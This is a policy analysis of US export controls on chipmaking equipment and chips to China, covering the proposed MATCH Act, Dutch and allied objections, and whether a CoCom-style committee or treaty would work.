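The allies' controls differed, and some foreign toolmakers sold to Chinese firms that were off limits to their American competitors, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China* (2025). A committee of US lawmakers therefore wanted broader bans on sales to China as a whole, rather than to particular chipmakers. Kilcrease (2025), in *Choking on Export Controls?*, considers the agreement with Japan and the Netherlands a political success but only a tactical victory.

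Even so, these differences cannot explain most of China's purchases, because American toolmakers depended on China about as much as their foreign rivals did. KLA, for example, made 41% of its 2024 sales there, according to TrendForce. Most of China's purchases probably involved machines that the United States also allowed its own firms to sell, or factories that it did not restrict.

The same machine can often make both ordinary and advanced chips, so a threshold based on a factory's stated output leaves room for mistakes and deception. Lowering the threshold would deny China more machines for advanced chips, but it would also block many sales of machines that make chips for cars and household appliances. Allies would have to accept a broader embargo, which is harder to ask of them than copying an American list.

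Smuggling matters more for chips than for machines. Journalists cited by Lind and Mastanduno found that, as of July 2025, smugglers had brought about $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China during the second Trump administration. The total could be considerably higher, since this figure comes from a single investigation. Still, it is small compared with the $38 billion that Chinese buyers spent with the five toolmakers in 2024.

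Even a small number of chips can be valuable to the military. The New York Times found more than a dozen state-linked organisations that had bought restricted chips, including some under sanctions for helping to modernise China's forces. The state academy that develops nuclear weapons obtained Intel and Nvidia chips that anyone could buy on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. American officials told CSIS that Chinese and Russian buyers could set up a shell company within days, and that investigators might take years to expose it.

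Chips are also easy to hide, since they can fit in a shoebox. A modern lithography machine is much harder to move secretly and to keep running without its manufacturer's help. That difficulty is no guarantee against smuggling, since smugglers delivered whole production lines to the Soviet Union in the 1970s and 1980s. But China has had less need to smuggle machines while it could buy so many openly.

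Chinese companies could also get computing power without smuggling, by renting it. In 2023 a Chinese company could legally use Nvidia's A100 chips through a foreign cloud provider, even though it could not import them. The BIS rule of November 2026 now restricts some of this use.

### Do the controls speed up Chinese innovation?

Critics of the controls argue that they have given Chinese companies a protected market and a strong reason to replace foreign suppliers. Their best example is Huawei, which developed its own operating system and AI processors despite American officials' attempts to cripple it. Lind and Mastanduno suggest that it may have come back stronger. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, analysts expect Chinese firms to keep gaining market share, with Huawei and Cambricon, another chip designer, benefiting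 most.

The argument that export controls encourage domestic suppliers is strongest for equipment, because chipmakers that cannot buy the best foreign machines have more reason to help local suppliers improve. Chinese equipment makers have gained market share since 2022.

China was already very good at absorbing foreign technology before the American chip controls. It came to dominate solar panels and electric-car batteries through large state support, foreign expertise and a huge home market, without the pressure of an American embargo. Beijing would probably have tried to build its own advanced chips anyway. The controls may have sped up some Chinese projects, but they did not create the ambition or the ability behind them.

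The comparison with CoCom is also weaker because China makes better use of foreign technology than the Soviet Union did. The Soviet Union often got little from a machine even when it had the manual, while SMIC has used DUV machines to make chips that many people thought required EUV. A leak of the same size therefore undermines the controls more today. Delays may also be shorter, because Chinese engineers are more likely to find a workaround.

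For now, the evidence of shortage is stronger than the evidence that the controls have backfired. Huawei had a strong incentive in September 2026 to present itself as a full replacement for Nvidia, so its admission about supply is fairly credible. Demand for AI chips is high everywhere, so some of the shortage would exist without the controls. But Huawei, unlike Nvidia, cannot have its processors made by TSMC on EUV machines. Better designs will only partly make up for this disadvantage until Chinese factories can make far more working chips from each wafer.

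## Can Washington set its allies a deadline?

A bill in Congress would give the Netherlands, Japan and other countries that make chipmaking equipment a deadline to match American controls on China. If they missed it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have to impose American controls on their companies' machines, parts and repair work. The first version, from April 2026, allowed 150 days, and a draft later that month allowed 240. The annual defence bill text released on 8 December includes a softened version, but Congress had not passed the bill as of 9 December. The Dutch government says it cannot accept the law.

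### What the April bill covers

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican congressman, introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act on 2 April with ten cosponsors from both parties. A companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *MATCH Act* (2026), followed on 13 April with two sponsors from each party.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) would keep certain machines out of China, regardless of the buyer. It would also cut certain Chinese factories off from almost anything linked to American technology, including simple machines.

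The ban on machines would cover equipment and components for which China and a few other countries, including Russia and Iran, have no comparable product in mass production. The bill also names some machines outright, most importantly immersion DUV lithography machines, which it covers "regardless of overlay". The Dutch and Japanese lists cover these machines only up to an overlay of 2.40 nanometres, so ASML can still sell less accurate ones without a Dutch licence. The bill would end those sales. It also names all cobalt deposition equipment, including a kind that BIS dropped from its own list in 2023.

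The list of factories includes any Chinese plant that makes advanced chips, and any plant that has ever belonged to Huawei, SMIC, the foundry Hua Hong, or the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. It also includes Chinese toolmakers, and companies that have a joint venture or research agreement with any of these firms. A company making simple chips for cars could therefore lose its foreign suppliers for helping a Chinese toolmaker test a machine. Existing factories that foreign companies still own and run, such as Samsung's in Xi'an, are exempt.

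For both purposes, a very slight link to American technology can be enough. Any controlled American content qualifies, as does a single chip presumed to come from a factory that uses American tools. BIS already applies a similar test in its Foreign Direct Product Rule, but exempts Dutch and Japanese exporters from the main equipment controls. The bill would make that exemption depend on what their governments do next.

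### How the deadline works

American officials would have 60 days to list the equipment and factories, and would start negotiating with allies at once. By day 150 they would have to certify that every allied supplier country had adopted equivalent controls, or give Congress the names of those that had not. BIS would then have to extend American controls to exports from the named countries.

The bill defines the allied suppliers as countries that make covered equipment, which includes components, but does not list them. Germany would probably count, because Carl Zeiss makes the optics for ASML's machines.

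Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards matching controls. An ally that acted late could still get the American controls lifted, but Washington would have to reimpose them if that ally later weakened its rules. The act would expire after five years.

Baumgartner offered a replacement text for a committee meeting on 22 April, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill that day, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). The two texts differ in several ways that matter to allies:

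| | Bill of 2 April | Substitute of 22 April |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to act | 150 days | 240 days |
| One extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Licences for covered sales | Refusal | Presumption of refusal |
| Servicing in covered factories | Licence needed, with a policy of refusal | Licence needed, with no blanket policy of refusal |
| Immersion DUV machines | All, by name | Apparently all, through entries on the American control list |
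| Companies that only cooperate with a listed firm | Covered | No longer covered |

The substitute is gentler overall but adds some pressure. BIS would have to write to the heads of allied equipment companies, setting out their obligations and the penalties for breaking them. BIS could also reimpose controls if an ally kept its law in place but applied it too leniently. The current Dutch rule, under which officials decide each case on its merits, might no longer satisfy Washington.

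The substitute offers American toolmakers some reassurance by stating that nothing in the act directs officials to adopt controls that allies do not match in practice.

### Where the bill stands

In July, senators were discussing the MATCH Act and two other chip bills alongside the annual defence bill, according to an article posted by Senator Banks's office (2026). Democrats voted against starting debate on the defence bill because of its cost and the war in Iran. The House passed its own defence bill that month by only 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*).

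The chip measures gained support in the autumn after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company that BIS put on the Entity List in November. American officials accuse the former executive of having links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Huang told Congress he had not shared sensitive information. The affair made Congress keener to pass all three bills, although it concerned chips and had little to do with Dutch machines.

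On the morning of 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that the MATCH Act might have to wait. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, had said the proposal was too broad and Congress might not amend it in time for the defence bill. But later that day a senior House Republican released the defence bill with the MATCH Act in it, according to Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026). Congress could still remove or change the measure.

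Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Reuters that the new version was softer than the original but would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can currently buy. Reuters did not say how long allies would have or whether officials could extend the deadline, so the 150-day and 240-day deadlines, which come from the April texts, may have changed.

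The House could vote within days. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reported on 9 December that the House Rules Committee would consider the defence bill that day, before final votes in both chambers. If Congress drops the measure from the bill, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress in January.

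### Day 151 for a machine already in China

Suppose a Chinese factory makes 7-nanometre chips with an immersion machine that ASML delivered in 2022. Suppose also that Congress passes the April bill unchanged, the Dutch government does not adopt matching controls, and Washington does not extend the deadline.

The machine can keep printing on day 151, because the bill does not order the factory to return it or switch it off. The deadline does not by itself forbid repairs either. BIS first has to publish a rule extending American control, and the bill sets no separate date for that. Officials could have the rule ready, or they could take weeks.

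Once the rule is in force, ASML would need an American licence to service the machine, and American policy is to refuse. A Dutch licence would not be enough. The bill defines servicing to include installation, calibration, repairs, software updates, training and troubleshooting, in person or remotely, so even an engineer in the Netherlands who diagnoses a fault over the internet would need a licence. The current exemption for Americans who work at allied companies would probably not help, because the new restriction would apply to servicing whatever the engineer's nationality.

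Spare parts would also stop. A replacement circuit board would almost certainly contain a chip that BIS presumes to be made with American tools. A plain metal bracket might fall outside the rule if its production had no American link, but ASML would have to check, and such simple parts alone could not keep a lithography machine running.

The factory could still use its own engineers and any parts it had stockpiled. It could also hire a Chinese repair company. American law would forbid this, but BIS would find it hard to stop. How long the machine stayed accurate would depend on what broke. The restriction would therefore work gradually, and it would give Chinese companies a strong reason to learn to maintain and copy Dutch parts.

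The April bill would probably still block servicing of the same machine in a Chinese factory that made only older chips, because it covers immersion machines throughout the country. If the machine were in Samsung's Xi'an factory, the exemption for existing foreign-owned plants would protect it. Under the substitute, the Dutch government's deadline would be day 240, or day 300 with the extension, and BIS would have more freedom to license repairs.

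### The case for a deadline

Supporters argue that current rules penalise American companies without denying China the machines, because allied competitors can still sell equipment that their own governments have not listed. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* says the bill's stated goal is to close these gaps, which put American producers at a disadvantage. FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an endorsement from a Washington advocacy group, says the bill "closes the allied gap".

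Negotiations have partly stalled. Allies have kept adding machines to their control lists, most recently in the EU's update of November 2026. But they have done much less to close the gaps that Kevin Wolf identified in February 2023, especially supplies to Chinese toolmakers and sales of unlisted equipment to advanced factories. After almost four years, it is reasonable to doubt that patient diplomacy alone will close them.

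The argument about lost sales is weaker. American toolmakers' business in China also boomed after 2022, and the bill would take some of it away by ordering BIS to apply nationwide controls to American covered equipment. Companies such as Applied Materials could lose Chinese customers, as could their foreign rivals. The American companies would mainly gain confidence that a Japanese competitor could not use sales in China to overtake them.

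A long deadline also gives Chinese buyers time to stockpile machines, as they did in 2023. Under the bill, officials who want an extension must explain how they are preventing this. The extra 90 days in the substitute give allies more time to change their laws, but they also let Chinese factories order more machines before the controls take effect.

### The Dutch objection

Dutch ministers have opposed the bill since at least June, when NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) reported a second cabinet visit to Washington in a short period. That month the Netherlands also joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to coordinate supply chains for chips and AI. The government hoped joining would persuade Congress that further restrictions on ASML were unnecessary, according to *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match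 Act* (Darroch, 2026).

The Dutch government hardened its language against the US bill to curb ASML's exports. In November it called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On 26 November Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went "far, far too far" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He and Prime Minister Jetten promised to do everything in their power to stop the bill. In December Sjoerdsma cut short a trip to the Gulf to lobby in Washington.

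Sjoerdsma's main argument is that "the Netherlands decides its own export control policy." He added that Dutch companies choose which countries they export to, but that goes too far, because his own government has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019. The MATCH Act would, however, weaken Dutch control over export policy. The Dutch regained the power to decide on licences when they began to control more DUV machines in 2024. Under the Act, they could avoid American controls only by refusing nearly all the same sales themselves, so they would gain much less by cooperating.

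He also warned that ASML might be unable to do any business in China. The April bill could nearly have that effect, because so many Chinese chipmakers might have a research agreement with a listed company or a local toolmaker. Under the substitute, ASML could probably still sell older types of DUV machine to factories that make ordinary chips.

Estimates of how much the MATCH Act would hurt ASML vary. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of sales are at risk, most of what ASML expects to earn in China this year. JP Morgan cut its forecast for ASML's total revenue in 2028 by 10%, about half of China's current share of revenue. ASML has repeatedly criticised the bill, saying it is likely to help Chinese toolmakers, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). Members of the Dutch parliament backed the government, and some wanted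 protective measures at the European level.

Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said in early December that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation and not impose them on one another. Japan has said less in public but may have as much to lose, since the bill could affect Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron, which relies heavily on Chinese customers.

Allies risk Chinese retaliation whichever way they respond. If the Netherlands adopts the controls, China can blame the Dutch government. If it refuses and Washington imposes them, Dutch ministers can say they objected, but that may not protect Dutch companies. The Nexperia dispute showed how quickly an American rule could lead to Chinese action against a company in the Netherlands.

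The same defence bill would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. This would partly answer the allies' complaint that Washington allows American chip sales to China while asking them to give up selling machines there. The ban may not stop sales of the H200, which is from an older generation.

### A harder threat than the Battle Act?

Under the Battle Act of 1951, the United States threatened to withhold aid from governments that let embargoed goods go to the Soviet bloc. The MATCH Act would instead override an ally's decision by regulating its companies directly. It would apply when a government had failed to pass a rule, even if no forbidden machine had been shipped.

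The April bill also allows less leniency than the Battle Act did. Under the Battle Act, the president could waive the penalty for most violations, and no president ever cut off an ally's aid. Under the April bill, officials from the Commerce and State departments make the decision, in coordination with Defense and Energy. They can postpone the deadline once but cannot exempt an ally permanently. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes the bill as an attempt to write into law what Commerce now decides for itself.

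American officials would keep some discretion. An ally passes if its controls have "the same practical effect" as the American ones, and officials could read that phrase generously to avoid a quarrel. Under the substitute, they could also approve individual licences despite the presumption of refusal, much as CoCom's exceptions softened the Battle Act. The Trump administration has already suspended one export rule as part of a truce with China, so allies may doubt that it would enforce this law strictly.

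ASML would probably obey an American rule, because its machines depend on American components. If it refused, perhaps because the Dutch government ordered it to honour its service contracts, Washington's main means of enforcement would be to cut off those components. That would also delay the EUV machines that TSMC needs to make Nvidia's processors.

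## Would a new Coordinating Committee for chips work?

A committee of the countries that make chipmaking equipment could start new controls in every member country on the same day and stop one member from selling what another had refused to sell. But if every member had a veto, as in CoCom, the committee would probably agree on fewer controls than the United States has adopted alone. It could also block American sales. In 2022 the United States and its partners restricted exports to Russia within weeks without a committee, though they were responding to an invasion.

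### CoCom and the present arrangement

| | CoCom | Chip controls in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Informal agreement, carried out under national laws | Separate national laws and an unpublished understanding from January 2023 |
| Target | The Soviet Union, its allies and China | China, though the Dutch and Japanese rules do not name it |
| Membership | 17 countries at most | No formal membership; mainly the United States, the Netherlands and Japan |
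| Who decides | All members; one objection blocks a change | Each government for itself, though Washington also regulates some foreign-made goods |
| Timing | One list for everyone, after reviews lasting more than a year | Separate schedules; the first Japanese and Dutch rules came about 9 and 11 months after the American ones |
| Exceptions | Any member could block another's sale | Each government licenses its own firms |
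| Enforcement | National police and courts, plus American penalties for some foreign firms | The same, but American rules cover many more foreign-made goods |
| American leverage | Aid at first; later technology and military protection | American technology, exemptions from the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR), military protection |

Differences in when allies' controls took effect have done the most avoidable damage. CoCom's changes applied to every member, whereas Chinese factories could stockpile Dutch and Japanese machines for much of 2023. Governments could fix this by agreeing on a common starting date, without giving anyone a veto. The Dutch and Japanese came close to doing so in September 2024, when they changed their lithography rules one day apart.

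CoCom's treatment of exceptions would be much harder for the United States to accept today. It asked for more exceptions than any other member, and its allies hardly ever objected, but they might now. If a new committee put AI processors on its list and copied CoCom's procedure, Nvidia would need the consent of every member government to sell an H200 to China. The Dutch would have a good reason to refuse, since they have given up sales of EUV machines there. An American president could then no longer offer China chips in a trade negotiation without asking the Dutch government first.

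### A supplier group, a bill and a treaty

Just Security proposes a "CoCom 2.0" with six members: the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. They would start with chipmaking equipment and later extend their controls to the rest of the chip supply chain. Germany would belong mainly because of its component makers, including Zeiss and Trumpf, which supply ASML. Membership would be voluntary, although Just Security also supports the MATCH Act's deadline for allies that do not cooperate. The proposal does not include a voting rule.

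Such a group would include only two of the EU's 27 countries. The EU would probably have to copy the group's decisions into its common list, so that companies could not export through member states with looser rules.

Wolf and Weinstein (2022) had a broader plan. They wanted a group of "techno-democracies" to control exports for reasons that the existing regimes do not cover, including China's pursuit of economic dominance, the security of supply chains and human rights. They warned that trying to do all this at once would probably fail, so they suggested a sequence:

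1. The allies sign a document recording the controls they have already imposed on Russia.
2. They adopt a charter for the new regime.
3. They test it on something fairly easy, such as aligning their rules on sales to military users in countries under arms embargoes.

Each member would need the legal power to restrict exports to a particular country, a power most allies then had only for Russia and Belarus. In return, members would face fewer restrictions on trade with one another, and most American extraterritorial controls would not apply to their exports. Wolf and Weinstein did not specify which countries should join first or how they would vote.

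A bill in the House of Representatives would require negotiations but would not create a committee. As introduced, U.S. Congress' *Semiconductor Technology Resilience, Integrity, and Defense Enhancement Act* (2025), or STRIDE Act, would direct the Secretary of State to seek common controls with every country that has significant chip capabilities. These controls would cover machines and their parts, design software, repairs, and materials such as photoresist and specialty gases.

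Allies would have no vote under the STRIDE Act. The Secretary of State would judge whether each country was doing enough. If a country was not, an American government board would have 21 days to produce a plan and act on it. The Secretary would also recommend how to apply the FDPR to that country's products and which of its companies to put on the Entity List. The original STRIDE bill offers allies few rewards and contains threats of its own, although Just Security presents it as the carrots to the MATCH Act's sticks.

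The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the STRIDE Act by 44 votes to 0 in April 2026, according to LegiList. The act is not among the three chip measures that Shepardson and Freifeld list in the December defence bill.

A formal treaty would bind its members most tightly. *A Proposal for a Semiconductor Export Control Treaty* (Brunel 2023) proposed one in a law journal. Under the version published by C4ISRNET (2024), each member could veto another's proposed exports. Brunel (2024) lists the same six participants as Just Security and names China, Russia, North Korea and Iran as targets. Of the proposals, this is the clearest about voting, and it would restore the strongest part of CoCom. But national parliaments would have to approve the treaty, a step CoCom's members had been keen to avoid.

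#### How Taiwan could take part

None of the other five governments has diplomatic relations with Taiwan. Taiwan could most easily join an informal group, because its officials could attend meetings without the other governments recognising it as a state. A treaty would need wording that avoids the question of statehood, such as "separate customs territory", the term under which Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization. The STRIDE Act does not create this problem for Washington, because the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 applies American laws about foreign countries to Taiwan.

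Taiwan may follow American rules even without a committee. Just Security reports that Taiwan's trade agreement with the United States obliges it to write the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) into its own export regulations. That would align Taiwan's controls with Washington's without giving Taiwan a say in what they cover.

### The argument against a revival

Lind and Mastanduno think Washington should not create another CoCom. In a 2025 article, they draw three lessons from the original: controls expand, restricted goods leak out anyway, and quarrels over enforcement divide the allies.

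They give several reasons why controls expand. Civilian and military technology are hard to separate. A Pentagon advisory report argued in 1976 that even ordinary computers deserved control, because using them would improve the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology. Crises add to the pressure for controls. After the invasion of Afghanistan, Americans were outraged to learn that Soviet troops had used trucks from a factory with Western equipment that officials had considered harmless. In 2023 the United States put six Chinese aerospace organisations on the Entity List after a Chinese balloon crossed the country. Politicians also gain by accusing their opponents of being soft on the rival. As the list grows, allies lose more trade and become less willing to enforce it, and Washington is tempted to punish their firms.

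Lind and Mastanduno also think cooperation is harder now than it was in the Cold War, for three reasons:

- **Allies feel less threatened.** Unlike the Soviet Union in CoCom's day, China poses no direct military threat to the Netherlands or Germany, and South Korea worries about being drawn into an American war with it.
- **They trade more with the rival.** The Soviet bloc was a minor trading partner for CoCom's members. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and it can retaliate by withholding minerals. The chairman of SK Hynix said of losing the Chinese market, "We won't be able to recover."
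- **They have no standing institution.** American officials negotiate with one government at a time, and the resulting rules differ in their content and starting dates.

Taiwan does not fit the first point well. The Chinese military surrounded its main island in exercises in May 2024, so Taiwan hardly needs persuading of the danger. But Lind and Mastanduno say it also fears antagonising China and suffering economic retaliation.

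Lind and Mastanduno argue against creating a formal regime, because joining one would force allies to choose publicly between Washington and Beijing. South Korea might refuse, and Washington would then have to impose sanctions on an ally. They also expect that Washington would be tempted to use the regime for other foreign policy aims, and cite Wolf and Weinstein's plans for human rights and supply chains as an example. They would prefer controls on a short list of items with direct military uses, and restraint in punishing allied firms.

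### How strong are the replies?

CoCom's record casts doubt on the claim that controls keep expanding. Allied pressure helped cut the number of embargoed items by more than half after the Korean War, although members tightened the controls again in the 1980s. The American chip controls have had no such check, and BIS expanded them substantially in 2023 and again in 2024, when it added 24 types of chipmaking equipment. A committee might therefore be one of the better ways to keep the list short.

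Defenders of a committee can also point out that few companies make chipmaking machines. Lind and Mastanduno accept that America and its allies dominated the relevant technology in both periods. But CoCom had to control a wide range of industrial goods, some of which neutral countries also made. Today the American, Dutch and Japanese governments could together cut off nearly all of China's foreign supply of chipmaking machines, and the Dutch government alone could cut off the supply of EUV machines.

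A chip committee could also have a narrower list. Japan's first set of controls covered only 23 types of equipment. But the current proposals would not keep the list narrow. The Just Security proposal would limit China's production of the simple chips in cars and refrigerators as well as advanced ones, and the STRIDE Act extends to chemicals. These plans would reproduce the expansion that Lind and Mastanduno warn about, and allies would lose much more trade than under a list limited to the machines for making advanced chips.

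The United States has more power over foreign companies now than in 1982, when a French firm could make its own turbine rotors, because almost every modern chip factory depends on American tools. This power could bring allies into a committee, since joining would let them replace American licences with their own. But using it can also hurt American companies. Lind and Mastanduno report that the American share of the world satellite market fell from 63% to 41% between 1998 and 2005, as foreign makers designed satellites without American parts to escape similar rules. Foreign chipmakers have the same incentive to replace American tools, though doing so would take much longer.

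Bown sees another danger in American penalties. In 1988 Congress threatened to penalize foreign firms that broke CoCom's rules, which gave allies a reason to keep new products off the common list, since their firms could not be punished for selling unlisted products. Today the incentive is closer to the opposite, because the FDPR can cover a Dutch machine whether or not the Dutch control it, and adopting a matching control may be the way to get an exemption.

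Bown still considers extraterritorial rules unsustainable in an alliance of democracies, because Dutch and Japanese leaders must persuade their own voters that the controls serve national security. On 30 November 2026, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch campaign against the MATCH Act, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). But Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, offered closer coordination "on an equal footing", which sounds more like the way a committee would work.

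A common rule might also protect companies from conflicting orders. In April 2026 China gave itself the power to forbid foreign companies operating there from obeying "unjustified" extraterritorial laws. Just Security argues that China could not use this power against ASML if the company were following a Dutch rule. China could easily find another way to retaliate, as it has before, but ASML would no longer face conflicting American and Chinese laws.

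### Would every member have agreed to the October 2022 rules?

The allies probably would not have agreed to all of the American controls. Bown reports that the Biden administration sought joint action but could not get the Dutch and Japanese to agree. After the rules took effect, BIS planned to ask other countries to adopt the same requirements, according to CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime*. Four years later, the Netherlands and Japan control many of the same machines, but neither has copied the American ban on supplying unlisted goods to advanced factories or the restrictions on citizens who work for them. A committee that needed everyone's consent would most likely have agreed on little more than a list of machines.

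CoCom's ordinary procedure was also slow. The timetable for its 1978–79 review allowed about 16 months between the deadline for proposals and the new list taking effect. At that pace, a proposal made on 7 October 2022 would have become law in February 2024. The United States instead acted first and negotiated afterwards, and the Japanese and Dutch rules took effect about five to seven months sooner. The comparison is a little unfair because CoCom was revising its whole list, and six governments discussing a few machines should need less time. But even a few months of talks would give Chinese buyers a warning.

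However, a veto over the common list would not have prevented Washington from acting alone. It kept many controls of its own alongside CoCom's, and it could have imposed the October 2022 rules on American companies while a committee debated a common version. It is less clear whether Washington could also have used the FDPR against the other members. If so, their veto would have meant little; otherwise, their firms could have continued to sell until their governments agreed.

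Allies might also have improved the rules. Bown thinks they could stop American officials from "seeing threats that are not there". Experts from other governments might have caught mistakes such as the cobalt deposition entry, which BIS later dropped, before the rules came out.

### The coalition against Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, 37 other governments joined the United States in restricting high-technology exports. The EU needed the consent of all 27 members, yet its ministers approved new export controls the day after the invasion. A group that requires unanimity can therefore act quickly, as CoCom also did when the Korean War frightened its members.

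Wolf and Weinstein argued that the Russia controls proved allies could change their laws and look beyond the existing regimes. They found that within months the allies had begun sharing information and coordinating enforcement, which would normally have taken years. They wanted to turn this cooperation into a permanent regime before the enthusiasm faded.

But the coalition also managed without a permanent regime. It faced an obvious aggressor that mattered much less to chip companies as a customer than China does. Wolf and Weinstein acknowledged that few issues would be as clear as "one country's brutal invasion of another" and that China would be more difficult. The episode is good evidence that allies can act fast when they agree on a threat, but much weaker evidence that a committee could create that agreement. If China attacked Taiwan, the allies might well move as quickly as they did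 in 2022, but by then Chinese factories would already have the machines.

### Something between a veto and a promise

Majority voting would avoid deadlock, but governments are unlikely to accept it. Four members could outvote the Dutch on a machine that only a Dutch company makes, and the Dutch trade minister already insists that his country decides its own export policy. If the Netherlands were outvoted and issued a licence anyway, the majority could do little about it.

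A committee could instead require agreement only from the countries that make a particular machine. The Netherlands and Japan would have to agree on immersion lithography, for example, but South Korea could not block the control. This rule would suit chip controls better than it would have suited CoCom's, since so few countries make each machine. The committee could also make it easier to remove items from the control list than to add them, as the National Academies panel recommended for CoCom.

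Individual sales could follow a weaker rule than CoCom's veto. Members of the regime for chemical and biological goods promise to consult one another before approving a sale that another member has refused. A similar promise for chipmaking machines would make it harder to backfill quietly. Each government would keep the final decision, so both The Hague and Washington would find the rule easier to accept than a veto, but a determined government could still consult its partners and then sell.

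The members would also have to settle who bears the cost, because the same rule can take far more business from one country than from another. Park argues that Washington must acknowledge and offset these uneven losses if it wants allies to keep cooperating. The original STRIDE Act sets aside no money to offset them.
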